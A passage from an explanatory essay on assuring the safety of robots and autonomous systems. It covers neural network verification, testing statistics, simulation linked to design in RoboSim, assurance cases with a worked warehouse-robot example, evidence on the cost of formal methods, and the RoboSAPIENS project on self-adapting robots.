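A theorem prover working alone can handle networks of at most a few hundred neurons, according to Daggitt and colleagues, while specialised solvers have verified properties of networks with up to millions. The York team chose Marabou partly because it had been twice as fast as 13 other tools in their own comparison, but that comparison dates from 2020. Anyone choosing a solver now would do better to start with the field's annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues,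 2025) reports that eight teams took part, on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the following year's round, in which the organisers again ran the tools themselves on standard hardware to compare their speed and scalability.

Proving conformance is difficult partly because of the number of neurons, but also because conformance has to hold over the whole range of inputs. A solver may be able to show that slight changes to one photograph never alter a large network's answer, because that question concerns a very small region of possible inputs.

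A faster solver would not be enough for perception networks, however. Attala and colleagues say that the availability of a specification for such networks is "not immediate". For a network that detects pedestrians, the counterpart of the Segway formula would be a program that gives the right answer for every possible image. If engineers had such a program, they would hardly need the network, except perhaps to save time or storage. Labelled photographs give the right answer only for the photographs that have been labelled.

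Engineers can instead specify that small changes in brightness must not change the answer, and a solver can check this. But if the detector misses a pedestrian in the original photograph, the property only guarantees that it will also miss them in slightly brighter and darker versions. Attala calls specifying recognition networks an open problem and suggests trying to rule out certain behaviours and situations, since an error bound like the Segway's is not achievable.

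Some useful rules hold even when the detector is wrong. For example, an engineer could prove that a robot never exceeds walking pace unless the detector has reported a clear path in each of the last ten images. The proof would treat the detector's answers as arbitrary, so it would hold for any network. The engineer would still need tests to estimate how often the detector reports a clear path when someone is standing in it.

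## Combining proof, simulation and tests in an assurance case

The pedestrian detector needs tests as well as proofs. Mousavi and colleagues argue that developers of autonomous systems in general need several approaches that corroborate one another and should not rely on any one. They consider a single universal language, tool or technique neither feasible nor desirable.

Gleirscher and colleagues note in a footnote that formal verification can check that violations are absent, while conventional testing can only check that they are present. Tests can still put an upper bound on the likely failure rate. If a robot fails in a fraction p of trials, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So 300 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the robot fails less than 1% of the time. Showing that it fails less than once in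 a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure, and they must resemble the robot's real work. But a test involves the real sensors, brakes and floor, so it can expose a mistake that all the designers' models share.

A simulator can run thousands of encounters overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of the robot. But it covers only a sample of the possible runs, and it simplifies the world. Gleirscher and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning that people who rely too heavily on poorly validated simulations may solve problems that don't exist in the real world.

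Runtime monitoring checks a robot against a rule while it works. The monitor observes the real machine in its real surroundings, so nobody has to predict every situation. But it covers only the run in progress, and its warning may come too late. For example, a monitor that measures braking detects a slippery floor only once the robot is sliding.

### Linking simulations to the design

In his Paris talk, Woodcock complained that roboticists usually start from a state machine that has no formal semantics and describes only the controller. They use it as a guide for writing a simulation, but nothing formally connects the two. He thought this affected cost, maintainability and reliability. In the abstract of his Verification Futures talk, he added that programmers write simulations ad hoc for particular simulators, in proprietary languages or general ones such as C++. If a programmer corrects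 a turning manoeuvre only in the simulation, the state machine keeps the mistake, and every later simulation is evidence about a design that the state machine doesn't describe.

RoboSim, the York group's notation for simulations, lets engineers check that a simulation is consistent with the RoboChart design. They describe the simulation in diagrams that don't depend on any particular simulator, and after the check they can generate code from the diagrams. Because a simulation runs in cycles and a design need not, the method includes checking whether the design's behaviour can fit into cycles. For example, a design that must react to an obstacle within 0.05 seconds does not fit a simulation that reads its inputs every 0.1 seconds. RoboSim also makes explicit some assumptions that programmers routinely leave unstated, which might include what happens to a signal that comes on and goes off again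 between two readings.

A simulation can be consistent with the design and still have the wrong physics, for instance if the simulated brakes work better than the real ones. RoboStar says its researchers have extended RoboSim with block diagrams of the physical robot, which support both automatic simulation and mathematical reasoning. It also reports that a York team won a hackathon on safe drones by designing a function that brings a drone home inside a mine. The team built RoboSim models for simulation and then used them in its safety case, a type of assurance case.

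### A small assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or dependable in a stated setting. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) write in *ACCESS* that "it is never enough to simply prove properties of a formal model", because someone must also justify the link between the model and the real software and hardware.

Goal Structuring Notation is the most widely used notation for these arguments. A diagram starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller ones, with a note on why the smaller claims support the larger. Engineers keep breaking claims down until evidence can directly support each of the smallest ones. They also attach any assumptions and the context, such as the site where the robot will work. They can mark a claim as undeveloped if they have not yet argued for it.

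Consider an invented robot that carries boxes around one warehouse hall. Its top speed is 1.5 m/s, and its sensor should detect obstacles 1.5 m ahead. The main claim is that it never hits a stationary obstacle in that hall. If the brakes start to act within 0.1 seconds and slow the robot by at least 1 m/s every second, it stops within

1.5 × 0.1 + 1.5²/(2 × 1) = 0.15 + 1.125 = 1.275 m,

which leaves more than 20 cm to spare.

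| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The sensor detects every obstacle within 1.5 m | Tests with the crates, racks and pallets in the hall, at positions that looked difficult in simulation |
| The brakes act within 0.1 seconds of detection | A model check that the software commands a stop, and timing tests on the real hardware |
| The robot never exceeds 1.5 m/s | A proof about the speed commands, and a monitor on the wheels |
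| Braking is at least 1 m/s² | Tests with a full load and worn tyres on the wettest floor allowed, and a monitor during use |
| If the other four claims hold, the robot stops in time | A proof in Isabelle |

The braking rate assumed in the proof becomes a claim in the assurance case, where it needs evidence from a test track. The same is true of the assumptions about the sensor.

Weak evidence for one claim also limits the whole case. If the sensor detects the obstacle in all 300 of its tests, it could still miss almost 1% of obstacles in use. A robot that meets 100 obstacles a day might then hit one nearly every day, however good the proofs are. The engineers would have to run far more tests, add an independent sensor, or replace "never" in the main claim with a rate they can defend.

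### Six propositions and a safety "diff"

Woodcock's Paris talk set out a position on assurance in six propositions, which also appear, at greater length and with some additions, as working hypotheses in his paper with Gleirscher and Foster. They concern integrated formal methods, meaning several formal methods used together, with their mathematical meanings linked. In plain words, the six are:

1. Integrated formal methods, supported by tools, can meet the challenge of assuring that robots are safe.
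2. Together with modern verification tools, they can automate the gathering of evidence.
3. There is no stable path to assured autonomy without them.
4. Success depends on integrating formal methods for different aspects of a robot.
5. Engineers who develop systems from models need the meanings of those models to be integrated too.
6. Empirical research is essential to determine whether integrated formal methods are effective.

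The warehouse case needs integrated methods because the stop command is an event, the braking is continuous motion, and the sensor's misses are probabilistic. An engineer can't use a result about one of these in a proof about another until somebody has defined what the two descriptions have in common. Gleirscher and colleagues said in 2019 that integrating the variety of methods robots require was "not currently possible".

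Woodcock also planned machine-checked assurance cases, in which a computer checks the argument and its links to the evidence. He wanted the arguments to be modular, so that engineers could maintain them as the system changed. He also wanted a safety "diff" that would highlight the parts of an assurance case that a change might invalidate, much as the programming tool diff lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file.

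Suppose the warehouse buys harder tyres, and tests show braking of only 0.8 m/s². The stopping distance rises to 0.15 + 1.5²/(2 × 0.8), or about 1.56 m, more than the sensor's range. A safety diff should flag the braking claim and the main claim, but not the model check of the stop command, because that model doesn't include tyres. If the engineers then lower the top speed to 1.4 m/s, the robot again stops in time, after about 1.37 m, but they must redo the check on the speed limit.

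### What the machine can check

Woodcock's colleagues built much of this. Simon Foster's York project CyPhyAssure produced Isabelle/SACM, which represents assurance cases inside Isabelle. SACM is an international standard for storing assurance cases as structured data. *ACCESS* has ten authors, including Foster and two people from the verification company D-RisQ, but not Woodcock.

Wei and colleagues describe software that records the type and location of each item an assurance case refers to, such as a spreadsheet of component failures, a design model or a proof. The record can also include a small program that checks the item. The software runs these programs, sends the proofs to Isabelle and marks any failures on the diagram. It can also translate the whole argument into Isabelle/SACM and check its logical integrity. When an engineer changes a model, the software can trace which parts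 of the argument depend on it, which is much of what Woodcock wanted from a safety diff.

The team tried this on an underwater vehicle. Its Last Response Engine sits between the operator and the autopilot and intervenes if the vehicle gets too close to an obstacle. The assurance case has a module for the whole vehicle and one each for the platform, the operator, the Last Response Engine and the autopilot. The argument about the Last Response Engine depends on those about the platform and the autopilot, so a problem with the autopilot can undermine a correct proof about the engine. UKRI's *CyPhyAssure*, the public funder's record of the project, reports that the work influenced how D-RisQ assures its systems and that D-RisQ described this in a report to Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation.

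None of these checks can establish that the evidence is adequate. Software can confirm that the file of sensor tests exists, contains 300 passes and supports the right claim. It can't detect that the testers used only pale cardboard boxes unless somebody has recorded the colours and written a rule about them. It also can't detect a hazard that nobody included, such as a forklift reversing into the robot. Wei and colleagues treat a case as complete once no unsupported claims remain, but they still require independent evaluation. That evaluation could take less time if software has already been used to deal with broken links and outdated proofs, and the evaluators could spend more of it checking whether the tests covered enough conditions.

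### The evidence on effectiveness and cost

The boldest proposition is that there is no stable path to assured autonomy without integrated formal methods. Yet Gleirscher and colleagues admit that strong evidence for the efficacy of formal methods in practice is "still scarce". Much of the existing evidence is anecdotal, comes from research laboratories or predates current tools, and few studies compare alternatives. They place a large fraction of this evidence at levels 6 or 7 on a scale where lower numbers mean stronger evidence, and they consider it too weak to support conclusions. Safety research in general has similar problems. They cite a review of one conference series in which about 86% of the papers lacked the guidance needed to reproduce their results.

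Whether the proposition is true depends largely on what "assured" means. If it means knowing that no run of the software breaks a rule, then something like a formal method is necessary almost by definition. If it means that a regulator can reasonably accept the risk, the proposition is empirical, and a robot with a long safety record and a convincing case built on tests, monitors and simple engineering would refute it. Gleirscher and colleagues offer a milder version, that acceptable safety is much more likely with these methods than without them. This is easier to believe but still needs evidence.

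They reply by proposing a programme of empirical research, in which researchers would learn experimental methods, measure costs and compare similar projects that do and don't use formal methods. They mention that the software economists Jones and Bonsignour recommend using 20 similar projects, ten in each group. Finding 20 similar robot projects would be hard, and the authors note that intellectual property rights make it difficult to collect data from industry. They also hold that engineers should not change their procedures without compelling evidence. By that standard, it is sensible for a company to wait for better studies.

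Later studies have not settled the matter. In *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) surveyed 216 professionals, who intended to use formal methods more and seemed to find them useful but hard to use. The survey measured opinions and intentions, not defects or accidents, and the 2019 paper had already used a draft of it as a source.

*Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (Chiari, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with seven practitioners at companies that use Dezyne, including ASML and Philips. Dezyne is a programming language for embedded software with a built-in model checker, and it generates C or C++ code from the checked program. The practitioners were generally positive. They said it helped with correctness and caused little disruption, and that they could handle large systems by splitting them into modules, though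 complex algorithms remained difficult. Because all seven worked for companies that had adopted Dezyne, the interviews are more informative about how adopters cope than about whether other companies would benefit. One of the paper's co-authors also works for Verum, which makes Dezyne.

Cost is the other obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues repeat an estimate by Jones and Bonsignour that one engineer would need 8,000 working days, or about 36 years, to prove the algorithms in Windows 7 correct, assuming 32,000 algorithms and four proofs a day. The figure is crude, and hardly anyone would want to verify all of Windows. The cost also falls when a company builds a family of similar systems. Gleirscher and colleagues cite arguments that, from the second or third use onwards, the benefits of a formal description outweigh the cost of maintaining it by up to a factor of ten.

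An AI that wrote proofs a hundred times faster than the engineer would cut the 36 years to about four months. But someone would still have to state correctly what each of the 32,000 algorithms should do, and keep those statements up to date. Jones and Bonsignour also worried that proofs often contain errors, citing an anecdotal figure of up to 100%. Checking proofs with a theorem prover largely removes that worry, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

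### Guarding learned components instead

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) prefer to trust learned components as little as possible. Critical control systems may need to fail less than once in a billion demands, and by the earlier rule, showing this would take about three billion failure-free tests. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require near-complete understanding of how such a system works, which they think is infeasible for machine learning. They favour layers of simpler guards around the learned component, some of them conventionally engineered and highly assured. They call proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative.

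This contrasts with attempts to assure the learned component itself, such as the York proof about the Segway's network. The objection has little force for such a small network, but it is much stronger for one that interprets camera images. The two groups agree more than this contrast suggests, because the underwater vehicle's Last Response Engine is a guard of the kind that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and a guard with a few states is well suited to formal proof.

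Guards are harder to build when they have to perceive the world. A guard that stops a car for pedestrians has to detect them, which usually takes another learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore conclude that learned components need some assurance too. They suggest using diverse components and defining narrow operating conditions for each. If two detectors each miss one person in 100, and their misses are independent, together they miss only one in 10,000. But if both miss the same people, perhaps those in dark clothes at night, the second detector adds nothing. So engineers need evidence about how often the detectors fail together, which a proof about either one alone won't provide.

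### Robots that change after deployment

A proof applies to one version of a model, so it may not hold after the robot changes. In the warehouse, a new state machine would require another model check. A retrained sensor network would need new detection tests, though a proof that allows for any output from the network would still hold. Moving the robot to another hall could invalidate the sensor and braking tests even if the software stayed the same.

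Mousavi and colleagues imagine a "verified autonomy store", in which components would be verified whenever developers submit or update them. It would also take in new evidence, such as test results from deployment. CyPhyAssure had a more ambitious aim. According to UKRI, automation could allow a robot to be recertified whenever its models change, perhaps through machine learning, and might lead to "self-certifying" robots. Such a robot could recheck its proofs, but it would be no better than any other software at judging whether its tests were adequate.

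RoboSAPIENS, a European project on robots that adapt their own software, is trying to put some of this into practice. RoboStar reports that Woodcock and Cavalcanti represented the project at the euRobotics Forum in 2025. Woodcock is not one of the 13 people who wrote the project's 2024 overview paper, so the project's design is better credited to Larsen, Cavalcanti and their colleagues.

The RoboSAPIENS project starts from a standard loop in which a robot monitors itself and its surroundings, analyses problems, plans a change and executes it, drawing on a shared store of knowledge. The project adds a step called "Legitimate" before execution to check that the planned change meets the safety requirements. If a wheel wears down, for example, the robot might plan to turn more slowly, and the new step would check that plan first.

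CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the European Commission's summary of the project up to June 2025, describes how the earlier York tools fit in. Architects complete a RoboChart model, annotate it with properties and RoboWorld assumptions, and verify it by model checking and theorem proving. The same properties and assumptions later go into the specification of the checks the robot performs while operating. A separate "trustworthiness checker", connected directly to the robot's controls, tests whether the assumptions still hold.

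That checker addresses a problem with the models that the Legitimate step relies on. The robot adapts because something unexpected has happened, so those models may be out of date just when they are needed. Time is also a problem. An hour-long model check is fine in an office, but a moving robot needs something safe to do while it waits. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but a ship without propulsion may drift onto rocks.

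The project's published results so far are mostly about finding problems and testing for them:

- *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) looked for routes that would make a vessel adapt. In July 2025 it still described the project as being in an early phase.
- *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) used a digital twin, a computer model that runs alongside a robot, to detect unfamiliar conditions. The researchers evaluated it on two industrial cases.
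- *UAMTERS* (2026) assesses the tests themselves. It uses mutation analysis, in which researchers make deliberate changes to software and see how many of them the tests detect.
- *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026) covers the project's four robots, and uses large language models to help people identify what could be uncertain about them.

This work should make the Legitimate step better informed, since the quality of a check depends on the uncertainties and tests that go into it. It doesn't show how often the step would approve an unsafe change, and CORDIS gives no measurements of that. According to AIODP's *RoboSAPIENS EU*, the project runs until 31 December 2026. RoboSAPIENS scheduled validation of its platform on four laboratory-scale cases to continue until the final month. Its target is technology readiness level 4, which means validation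 in a laboratory, so trials in working factories and at sea would have to come later.
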